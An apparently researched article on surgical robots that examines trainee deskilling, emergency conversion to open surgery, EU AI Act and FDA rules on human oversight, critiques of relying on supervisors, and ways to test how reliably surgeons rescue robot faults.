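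Robotic surgery has spread quickly in hernia repair. *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair* describes one health system where the robotic share rose from 8.7% in 2017 to 66.0% in 2024. Robots seem to have replaced more open surgery than keyhole surgery, although the paper interprets the change as robots replacing keyhole rather than open surgery. The open share fell by 34 percentage points, from 63.2% to 29.2%, and the keyhole share by about 23. These figures cover all the system's operations, not just those that trainees attended, but a fall in open operations leaves fewer for trainees to practice on.

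US training rules do little to prevent this. The accreditation council for residency programs sets minimum numbers of operations, mostly by organ and not by method. A general surgery resident needs 85 hernia repairs, for example, with no minimum for open repairs. One of the few minimums for open surgery is five thoracotomies, in which the surgeon opens the chest between the ribs. Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025) lists an average of six. The same residents averaged 1,117 major operations, well above the required 850, so a resident can do many operations but very few thoracotomies.

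### Converting to open surgery in an emergency

A surgeon who has trained mainly on robots may have to open a patient quickly in an emergency. No study appears to have measured how well such surgeons do this. Beane concluded that residents who specialized early would not be adequately prepared, but he based this on their training and did not study how they performed in emergencies.

Argento, Rendina and Maurizi (2026), in *Complex Thoracic Resections in the Minimally Invasive Era*, reviewed the evidence on chest surgery. Trainees' exposure to open surgery has a documented decline, but the data do not directly show whether their competence is falling too. The review found no established evidence that experience with keyhole surgery prepares a surgeon to manage an open chest in an emergency. The anatomy is the same, but in open surgery the surgeon stands differently, sees from another angle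 and relies more on touch.

Patients whose operations switch from keyhole to open surgery do about as well as those who had open surgery from the start, provided the team acts promptly and competently. But Argento and colleagues point out that nearly all of this evidence comes from hospitals with a lot of experience in open surgery. We can't use it to predict how patients will fare when the surgeon has opened only six chests.

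*Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons* cites a national survey in which Irish trainees were less confident about abdominal and vaginal hysterectomy in 2021 than in 2014. But *Training for Rectal Resection in the Era of Total Neoadjuvant Therapy* notes that confidence is a poor measure of competence in people with little experience. Trainees who know their limits may also be safer than those who don't.

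Surgeons will not get much practice from converting robotic operations to open surgery. In *Real-world performance of the SSI Mantra™ robotic system*, a study of an Indian surgical robot, teams converted 152 of 3,694 operations (4.1%). At that rate, a surgeon who does 100 robotic operations a year converts about four, often with time to plan the incision. A torn pulmonary artery leaves no time to plan, and a surgeon may go years without seeing one.

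### Learning to steer a camera with AI

Beane's residents lost practice to senior surgeons. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants* (Nelson, Kas and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when software takes over part of the thinking. The researchers taught beginners a task modeled on steering the camera in keyhole surgery. They ran the experiment at Case Western Reserve University with co-author Brooke Macnamara of Purdue University, who studies how AI affects skill.

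The 24 participants, aged 18 to 25, used a mouse and keyboard to move a virtual rod with a camera at its tip until they could see a circle inside a box. The camera pointed 45 degrees away from the rod, so pushing the rod forward shifted the view sideways instead of zooming in. Turning the rod turned the picture but not the controls, so a movement that had looked vertical then looked slanted or even backward.

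The team randomly divided the participants into three groups of eight. One group had no help. Another saw an extra picture of the rod and the box from the corner of the room, which showed the situation but not what to do. The third had a guide that showed where to move the mouse and which key to press. Both kinds of help simulated a future AI and included deliberate errors. Everyone practiced in four weekly sessions, then did 45 trials without help in a fifth.

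In that final test, participants who had practiced with the extra picture took a path 1.78 times as long as the ideal one, compared with 1.95 times for those who had practiced alone and 2.59 times for those who had followed the guide. The guided group did worst on all four performance measures, and significantly worse than the extra-picture group on one of them, a different measure of path length.

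Nelson and colleagues concluded that there was no significant reliance on the AI, because the guided group did not get significantly worse when the guide was removed. To judge whether the guide had held back learning, the natural comparison is between the guided group and people who practiced alone. The gap between 2.59 and 1.95 is large but could be due to chance. With eight people in each group, the results are compatible with the guided group moving anywhere from about 10% less to 75% more than the unaided group.

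The guided participants also varied much more than the others. Perhaps some used the guide to learn the controls while others just followed it. The team calls this a pilot study and plans a larger one. For now, the result is a reason to be more wary of step-by-step instructions than of displays that leave the decision to the learner.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Neither Beane's study nor Nelson's could detect deskilling, because neither compared how well the same surgeons performed by hand before and after some years with a robot. Detecting a failure to acquire skill would require checking whether newly qualified surgeons perform worse by hand than earlier ones did at the same stage.

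A hospital can easily overlook such a failure, because conversions will go well as long as senior surgeons who learned open surgery are around to help. The hospital may discover what its younger surgeons can't do only after the older ones retire.

Until then, results with the robot may look good, as they did for the Austrian colonoscopy trainees who used AI. In *The impact of robot-assisted frameless brain biopsy on performance differences*, residents using a robot averaged 108 minutes per procedure, compared with 132 for senior surgeons. The seniors may have taken the harder cases. Either way, the residents' speed with the robot is little evidence of whether they could find the target without it.

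### Why the first automated steps may matter most

In the Ohio lung operations, senior trainees did the largest share of the work on a simple step, cutting the ligament below the lung, and the smallest share around the pulmonary artery. Robots are also likely to begin with simple steps, such as holding the camera or doing the suctioning that Beane's residents often did at the bedside. The step SRT-H performs is part of gallbladder removal, in which *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reports that residents increasingly get their first console training.

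Suppose an operation has ten steps of equal length and the trainee does the two easiest. If a robot takes over those two, it automates a fifth of the operation but removes all of the trainee's practice. The senior surgeon still does the other eight steps and may not notice any difference.

Surgeons seem to use the easy steps of an operation to decide which trainees to trust with the hard ones. At Ohio State, sixth-year trainees did 3% of the work around the pulmonary artery, measured by time, and seventh-year trainees did 17%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the surgeons gained confidence in the trainees during simpler parts of the operation. If a robot does the simple steps, trainees have less opportunity to earn that trust, and surgeons may hesitate to give them harder steps instead.

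Automation could also help trainees. A surgeon who no longer has to do the routine parts may have more patience for teaching, and a robot could repeat a step the same way until the trainee understands it. The students who practiced with the self-stopping drill and the doctors who trained with AI in colonoscopy showed no sign of harm. But both groups still did the manual work themselves, which an autonomous robot would take over.

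There is little evidence on how trainees learn with robots that cut by themselves. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* studied operations in which a robot milled the knee for an implant and the assisting residents changed periodically. Changing residents did not significantly affect the length of the operation or the position of the implant. That is good for patients, but it may also mean that the residents had become optional, like those Beane observed.

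### Simulators and second consoles

Simulators are the most obvious remedy because trainees can practice without risk to patients. They teach people to control the robot, and residents in Beane's study who practiced on them sometimes impressed a surgeon enough to get more time at the console. But simulators can be hard to access. The da Vinci's simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to wait until the operating room was empty in the evening. More recently, 41.8% of the 735 Italian trainees and young surgeons in *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties* had no usable simulator.

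According to some of the senior surgeons Beane interviewed, a more serious weakness of simulators is that they include too few of the ways an operation can go wrong. Someone who will supervise a robot needs to practise handling those problems. Simulators of open surgery would help trainees prepare for converting a robotic operation to an open one, but Argento and colleagues found that these are particularly scarce for the lung, and that researchers have properly validated few lung surgery simulators of any kind.

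A second console lets the surgeon hand over control to a trainee and take it back instantly. *Overview of dual console robotic training for surgical residents*, a review of 12 studies with 1,267 participants, found that trainees with access to a second console got to do more and acquired more skill. But one of those studies found no significant difference in speed between 20 medical students who learned knot-tying on a dual console and 20 who learned on a single one.

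The lung operations at Ohio State show the limits of second consoles and simulator training. Every operation used two consoles, and every trainee had passed 13 simulator modules and assisted in ten operations before operating from a console. The senior trainees still did less than a quarter of the work. Equipment can make it safer for a trainee to operate, but the surgeon must be willing to let them.

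Agreeing on a goal before an operation might help with that. *Impact of case-specific learning goal on robotic-assisted surgery care delivery* (Meara, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 robotic hernia and gallbladder operations, in which residents with a specific, manageable goal tended to need less guidance (a correlation of 0.66). The same people rated both the goal and the guidance on one form, so part of the correlation may reflect their general impression of the resident.

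### Manual cases, graded automation and regular tests

Training bodies could require trainees to do more operations by hand. Argento and colleagues want them to consider a minimum number of open chest operations (thoracotomies) but acknowledge that nobody knows what it should be. One surgeon needed about 30 cases to get a basic grasp of a difficult keyhole lung operation and 90 to become proficient. If thoracotomy takes anywhere near as many cases to learn, five are unlikely to be enough.

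The requirement also burdens patients, because open lung surgery hurts more and takes longer to recover from. A program can't ethically open a chest just so that a resident can practice, but it can make sure residents attend the operations that have to be open anyway, or send them to hospitals that do many. Bone milling is easier because the joint is open whether a robot or a person prepares the bone, so a resident could do some of these operations by hand under supervision with less extra harm.

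Another approach is to let trainees use automation for a task only after they can do it by hand. A resident would place stitches by hand to a set standard before supervising a robot that stitches. The resident would then at least have some idea of what a bad stitch looks like. Programs already do something similar with teleoperated robots. Stanford Medicine's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) describes what residents must complete before they may sit at the console. No study seems to have tested this approach with an autonomous surgical robot, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on small experiments such as Nelson's.

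Airline pilots must pass simulator checks throughout their careers. An opinion piece in MJA InSight+ (2023) presents airlines' use of simulators as a model and criticizes surgeons' training on cadavers and animals for consisting of one-off events. Regular tests would suit supervising surgeons because they could reveal both a senior surgeon who has lost a skill and a junior one who never had it.

Testing alone does not preserve a skill, since automation seems to have weakened pilots' manual flying despite regular checks. The test would also have to cover conversion to open surgery, because a surgeon can pass an exam at the console and still be unable to open a chest. Argento and colleagues therefore suggest that competence in keyhole surgery should include readiness to convert. They also recommend that whole teams rehearse emergency conversions, which costs little. The German teams that rehearsed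 resuscitation around a robot were still faster several months later.

### Skills that surgeons no longer need

All of this takes time and money, and one could argue that a skill nobody needs is not worth keeping. Surgeons have let skills go before. *Through the scope, through the years* describes keyhole operations to clear the bile duct, which residents now rarely do because an endoscopic procedure has largely replaced them. Each additional year in practice raised a surgeon's odds of success by 4%, so the skill may be concentrated among older surgeons. That may be acceptable, since most patients can have the endoscopic procedure.

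Robots may also reduce the need for open surgery. Argento and colleagues cite a multicenter study in which surgeons converted 3.6% of robotic lung operations to open surgery, compared with 12.9% of keyhole operations. If the patients were otherwise similar, each robotic conversion would have to be about three and a half times as dangerous as a keyhole conversion before robotic patients suffered more harm from conversions overall than keyhole patients did. A hospital could reasonably choose the robot even if its surgeons were getting worse at opening the chest.

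However, the hospital could not then also count on those surgeons as its safeguard. If the plan is for the surgeon to finish by hand when the robot fails, finishing by hand is still part of the job. Surgeons who rarely do it will find the skill harder to keep, but their patients will need it just as much.

A hospital could let most of its surgeons stop maintaining their skill in open surgery if it had another fallback. A colleague experienced in open surgery could take over when scar tissue blocks the robot's path and the patient is stable. If a pulmonary artery is bleeding, that colleague would already have to be in the building, and someone would have to have trained them.

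## Laws and policies that rely on a supervising human

Hospitals now decide for themselves how to make sure someone can step in when a surgical robot fails. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon regulate part of this by requiring companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. AI in surgical robots will usually count as high-risk.

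### Which robots Article 14 will cover, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply to medical devices yet. The whole Act was originally due to apply by August 2, 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for AI in medical devices to August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would follow were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

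Some robots may remain exempt from the requirement for much longer. A system that is on the market before August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, so the deadline for robots intended for public hospitals could depend on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

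In 2025, the EU's AI Board and Medical Device Coordination Group published non-binding guidance on how the AI Act applies to medical devices. According to MDCG (2025), AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if an independent body has to assess it. It must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output. A robot that learned to operate from examples, like SRT-H, would meet that definition. A bone mill that only follows an approved path might not, although a surgeon has to watch it in much the same way.

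The AI Act's scope may also shrink. MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption in the 2026 negotiations and medical devices did not. It now hopes to get one through a revision of the EU's device laws. The Commission proposed such a change in December 2025, and according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would mean that the AI Act applies to medical devices only to a limited extent. Human oversight could still be required, because the EU plans to write equivalent requirements into the separate laws that govern exempted products.

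### What the duties would require in an operating room

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a system to enable its overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. Another article of the EU AI Act requires the organization using the system, usually a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

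To understand a robot's limits, a surgeon has to know where it is likely to fail. The training data for SRT-H, for example, excluded gallbladders with abnormal anatomy, so a surgeon using such a robot would need to know which abnormalities were left out. A manufacturer could list them in the manual, but surgeons show their understanding better if they can look at a patient's anatomy and predict that the robot will have difficulty. The 2026 amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organizations that use AI must now support their staff's knowledge of it, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

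Monitoring must let the surgeon detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A screen that shows the cutter's position would not reveal a faulty registration. To detect one, the surgeon would need an independent measurement, such as a new X-ray with the tool in view.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. The system must enable its overseer to "remain aware" of it, but a surgeon can be aware of the bias and still fall for it. Surgeons accepted about 61% of the wrong AI incision lines, and a warning alone would probably not have helped them recognize more of the errors. The Act also sets no limit on how much over-reliance is acceptable, so a manufacturer might try to comply just by adding a paragraph about the bias to the manual.

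Output is harder to interpret when it is a movement. The surgeon has to work out what the robot is about to do and, if it pauses, why. This was already a problem with the self-stopping drill in Leipzig. A robot could display the reason for each stop and its next movement. SRT-H's planner already describes the next task in words, but the robot could still make the wrong movement after a correct description.

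Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the surgeon be free not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A surgeon can't reverse a cut, so this freedom matters most before the robot acts. It is little use to a surgeon who can't do the step by hand. Article 14 does not require anyone to check that surgeons have kept that skill, although a hospital's duty to choose competent overseers might.

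Finally, the surgeon must be able to interrupt the robot with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". During an operation, there may be no such state for several seconds at a time. If a robot has half closed a clip on an artery, freezing could be more dangerous than finishing. Under the MDCG guidance, the software of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow people to intervene in critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk.

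A manufacturer could reconcile the two by defining a safe state for each part of the operation and having the robot continue to the nearest one when the surgeon presses the stop button. But supervision offers no protection during any seconds when the surgeon can't stop the robot, so the robot would have to be safe enough by itself during that time.

When an AI system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for surgery. If two surgeons had each independently accepted 61% of the wrong incision lines, both would have accepted 37% of them. In practice a second check would help less, because a line that fools one surgeon is more likely to fool another.

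### What the US regulator expects

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act for surgical robots. The FDA instead looks at whether people can use a device safely, which manufacturers show partly through human-factors tests. In these tests, people similar to the intended users carry out realistic tasks in a simulated setting while observers record errors and near misses. If a surgeon has to take over from the robot to prevent serious harm, the test should include that takeover.

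In May, the FDA (2026) finalized guidance on what human-factors information manufacturers should submit. The guidance sorts submissions into three categories and adds considerations about how complex the user interface is and what could go wrong in use (DiAngelo, *Final human factors submissions guidance offers revamped documentation system*). It complements earlier guidance on applying human-factors methods to medical devices (FDA, 2026).

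That earlier guidance, from 2016, recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users. This is enough to find many design flaws, such as a stop button that people can't reach, but too few to measure how reliable supervisors are. Even if all 15 surgeons took over successfully, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. Participants in a short test also have reason to expect that something will go wrong, unlike a surgeon who has watched the robot succeed a hundred times.

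In September 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on robotic surgery, apparently its first formal guidance on the subject. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, an insurer's summary, the guidance covers teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, although the FDA considers some of its recommendations relevant to them. A robotic bone mill fits neither category neatly, because a surgeon supervises it but does not teleoperate it. The FDA scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for December 2 and 3, 2026, to discuss terminology, benefits, risks and future policy.

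In other documents, the FDA also treats autonomy as something that needs its own rules. FDA slides from August 2026 list surgical robots with autonomous assistance features among autonomous medical devices. In a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the agency proposes to base its expectations on a device's clinical significance and level of autonomy, according to the law firm Katten. The paper sets no requirements and is not specifically about surgery.

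### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is a well-known argument against laws of this kind. Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, compared the requirements of 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't meet these requirements, because they are poor at recognizing when an algorithm is wrong and often overrule it when it is right.

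Green also argues that such policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes flawed algorithms easier to adopt and shifts responsibility from the agency and the company that sold the algorithm to the person using it.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen in surgery:

rate of harm = rate of faults × (1 − rescue rate)

As an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator will accept one harmed patient in 10,000 operations and assumes that surgeons prevent harm in 90% of the cases where a robot goes wrong. It could then approve a robot that goes wrong in 10 of every 10,000 operations. If surgeons actually prevent harm in only half of those cases, the robot will harm five patients in 10,000, five times as many as the regulator meant to allow.

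Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. An official may never find out that the algorithm was wrong about someone, whereas a surgeon sees some failures immediately, such as a cut artery. Green's doubts about people's ability to supervise algorithms therefore apply more to hidden faults, such as a slipped registration. He also worried that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. That concern applies to surgery even if surgeons correct many failures, as long as regulators expect them to correct more than they do.

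In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that after an accident, the nearest human protects the technology by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly in control, put the plane into a stall. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them obscures how automation had affected their skills and their understanding of what was happening.

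A surgeon who has two seconds to press a stop button could end up in the same position. Article 14 could make this more or less likely. After an accident, the manufacturer could argue that the stop button and the warning about automation bias gave the surgeon everything necessary to prevent the accident. The surgeon could reply that the law required a robot that people can oversee effectively, and that nobody could have reacted in time.

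Blame does not always fall on the surgeon. Both patients in the TruDi lawsuits sued the company that had sold the navigation system.

*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends universal standards for levels of autonomy to make responsibility clearer. Such standards would at least end disagreements about whether bone milling is Level 3 or Level 4. But a fair judgment of blame depends on whether the surgeon could have seen a particular fault and had time to stop it, which can't be determined from the robot's level of autonomy.

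### The case for keeping surgeons in charge

Many doctors and researchers want AI to assist physicians rather than replace them. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize AI's assisting role. The patients interviewed at Vanderbilt also wanted a surgeon in the room who could step in.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an article in *Frontiers in Science* mostly by clinicians and engineers in London, predicts that surgeons will do less of the operating themselves but remain the leaders and main decision-makers. It gives three reasons why AI is unlikely to make the decisions alone:

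- As long as people have a role in the operation, it will be unclear whether the human, the algorithm or the manufacturer is liable for an error.
- AI that learns from data will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and operations that nobody has done before.
- Surgeons generally have the best access to what is happening in the operation and the best understanding of it.

The liability argument supports having someone in charge, but it doesn't show that this person can prevent harm. The article's solution is for AI to suggest several next steps, each with a probability of success, and for the surgeon to choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out. This would make it clear who decided, but from Elish's point of view, that clarity has a drawback if the surgeon had no practical way of knowing that the suggested option was wrong.

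The point about unusual situations is stronger, because a surgeon can reason about a situation that is new to both the surgeon and the AI. Supervision can also work, as the operator's corrections to STAR's stitches showed, but those faults were easy to see and the stitches were easy to redo. Surgeons are most valuable in unusual situations, and these are also the situations in which taking over is hardest, as Bainbridge pointed out about plant operators.

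The point about understanding may not hold for a surgeon who has only watched a screen for the past hour. That surgeon may know less about the operation than the robot's sensors have recorded. The article also predicts that AI will almost certainly become better than surgeons at forecasting outcomes during an operation. If so, a surgeon who overrules the AI will sometimes make the outcome worse.

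### When people and AI do better together

The same article cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Combining people and AI tended to lower performance in making decisions, while results were better for creating content, such as text.

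Combining people with an AI also tended to beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

The experiments suggest that surgeons help most while robots still perform clearly worse than they do, and that surgeons' interventions could become harmful as robots improve. But the experiments are only indirect evidence about surgery, because deciding what to believe about a case is different from stopping a moving instrument. Average performance can also be the wrong measure when some errors are much worse than others.

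Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in 1 step out of 1,000. A surgeon stops 60% of the mistakes in time but also interrupts 2% of the good steps. In 10,000 steps, the surgeon prevents 6 of the 10 mistakes and interrupts about 200 good steps. If a needless interruption counts as much as a dangerous mistake, adding the surgeon lowers the share of steps handled correctly from 99.9% to 98.0%.

Supervision still benefits the patient if a mistake does more than about 33 times as much harm as a needless interruption (200 divided by 6). A cut bile duct does well over 33 times the harm of a half-minute delay, but a mistake may not do 33 times the harm of interrupting the robot while it is controlling bleeding. A supervisor can therefore be valuable even when the robot is better on average than any surgeon, as long as interruptions do little harm and the surgeon catches some of the worst mistakes.

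### Testing supervision like any other safety component

One can accept Green's criticism and still want a surgeon to watch the robot. The surgeon's supervision would be a safety component, like an alarm or an emergency brake, and the manufacturer could count on it only as far as tests had shown it to work. Green proposes something similar for governments. An agency would have to present evidence that people can oversee an algorithm as planned, and the public could then review the decision.

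According to the MDCG guidance, the AI Act requires manufacturers to validate human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* recommends that trials of surgical robots measure how well people and machines work together as well as how patients fare. Neither source specifies how many faults a supervisor should catch.

A test could give surgeons a simulated operation with planted faults and measure four things:

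- the share of faults of each kind that surgeons rescue
- how often they interrupt the robot when nothing is wrong
- how long they take to gain effective control
- the condition of the simulated patient at the end

The robot should also go through the same faults without a surgeon supervising, because only the difference between the two sets of results shows what the surgeon contributes. SRT-H, for example, often corrected itself. A surgeon who kept stopping such a robot when it was about to do so would appear to have made many rescues that the robot didn't need.

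Such a test would have to be larger than the usual human-factors test. To show with 95% confidence that surgeons rescue at least 90% of faults of one kind, a manufacturer would need 29 surgeons who each met the fault once and all rescued it. If one surgeon failed, it would need 46 in total. Testing on this scale is practical for a few important faults but not for every fault engineers can think of, so the manufacturer would have to concentrate on those for which its safety case depends on the surgeon.

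If surgeons did badly in testing, the manufacturer could slow the robot near vessels, add an independent alarm or limit the robot to simpler cases, and then test again. It could also stop relying on surgeons to catch the fault being tested and make the robot safe enough without their intervention. The surgeon could stay in the room in either case, since a person who catches only some faults is still useful.

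Testing how often trained surgeons miss a robot's faults could also make blame fairer. If 40 out of 100 miss a fault in a test, it is hard to argue that a surgeon who missed it in an operation was careless. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. These logs could help investigators establish what the robot did and, if they record what the display showed, what the surgeon could see.

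A test can include only faults that someone has thought of, which is a serious limitation because much of the case for keeping surgeons in charge concerns unexpected events. People independent of the manufacturer could choose the faults and keep them secret, which would at least stop the company from training surgeons for the test. Hospitals could also report each takeover and each fault that surgeons discovered too late, although these reports would still omit faults that nobody discovered.

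A rescue rate measured with one version of the software may not hold after an update. If an update eliminated the obvious faults but left the subtle ones, surgeons would rescue a smaller share of the faults even though fewer patients came to harm. A regulator that set only a minimum rescue rate would reject the safer version, so it would have to limit the harm done by the robot and the surgeon together.
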